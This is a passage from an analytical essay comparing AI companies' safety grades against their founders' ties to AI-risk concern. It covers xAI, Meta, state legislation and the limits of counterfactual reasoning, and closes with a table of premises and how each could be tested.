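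| xAI | Frequent warnings from Musk, none from the company | F (0.65) | D | F | F |

The three companies with the strongest ties took the top three places out of nine. If every ranking were equally likely, this would happen one time in 84. The result supports Alexander's prediction, but the benefit looks small on existential safety, where it matters most. In that category, which covers plans and research for preventing a catastrophe, the three scored D or D+ and the other six failed. Panel members called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate".

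xAI's score suggests that a founder's fear is not enough. The panel found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the danger thresholds in its policy to decisions about releasing models. In June a former xAI engineer, who now runs an AI safety think tank, sued the company for allegedly firing him because he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If staff with influence are what improve a company's safety work, xAI's low grade is what Alexander would expect, despite its founder's warnings.

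Meta did better than xAI, although Meta's leaders were much less worried about AI risk. It has published a fairly detailed safety framework and pays outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the panel criticised it for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

The companies' positions on legislation do not fit the same pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. Google's links to DeepMind's worried founders made no visible difference on that bill. However, a trade association does not always represent the views of every member, and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign.

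### Why the comparison can't settle the question

Five companies are too few to separate the effect of ties from other differences between them, and founders worried about AI risk were not assigned to companies at random. For example, xAI is much younger than Meta or Google DeepMind, and any new company might have weak safety procedures while it tries to catch up.

Meta has also become a less useful comparison, because by 2026 one of its top executives had a tie to the safety-concerned community. Before Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer, he co-wrote a paper with Hendrycks warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors make bioweapons. The institute found that Meta put more emphasis on catastrophic risks after its leadership changes in 2025.

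Companies also influence one another. If Meta copied its safety framework from companies with stronger ties, it would have done worse without their example, and comparing it with them makes the ties look less useful than they are. But if OpenAI and Anthropic pushed Meta and xAI to hurry, the ties also did harm that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own grades do not reflect. New laws may have improved every company's policies at once, since the institute noted that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

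The grades are also not neutral. The panel included Krueger and Stuart Russell, who have long worried about extinction, and it assessed, among other things, how openly companies discuss extreme risks. A company with many safety-concerned researchers is likely to do the kind of work such a panel values. The scores can also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, rated xAI slightly above Meta, 1.17 to 1.10. The institute has since added measures of major safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of xAI's fall.

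The answer also depends on when the imagined history departs from the real one. Alexander imagines the AI race without Anthropic but with OpenAI and xAI, although fear of AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. If nobody worried about AI had started or funded an AI company from 2010 onwards, OpenAI might not exist and DeepMind might have struggled to raise money. If the ties had ended only in 2020, OpenAI would already have built GPT-3.

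### What each side has to show

Some of the premises behind these arguments are open to evidence, while others depend on a history that never happened.

| Premise | Who needs it | How far anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that dismiss the danger would otherwise have led the field | Alexander | Only indirectly, from records of how close they were |
| Public alarm follows what AI can visibly do | Alexander | By repeating the same poll questions before and after major releases and accidents |
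| Worried staff make a company's models safer | Alexander | By auditing safety work and the computing power it receives |
| Worried people sped AI up by a lot | Critics of the ties | Partly, from the dates of competitors' unreleased models |
| Reassuring messages outweighed the warnings | Critics of the ties | By sampling company statements, weighting them by audience and testing how people understand them |
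| Franker warnings would have moved governments sooner | Critics of the ties | Partly, by comparing lawmakers who received blunt briefings with similar ones who did not |

OpenAI may not have sped AI up much by releasing ChatGPT, since early versions of Claude and Sparrow already existed and a similar chatbot might have appeared fairly soon anyway. But safety-concerned people had helped build both systems, so they are little evidence of how long Meta, or a Google without DeepMind, would have taken to build one.
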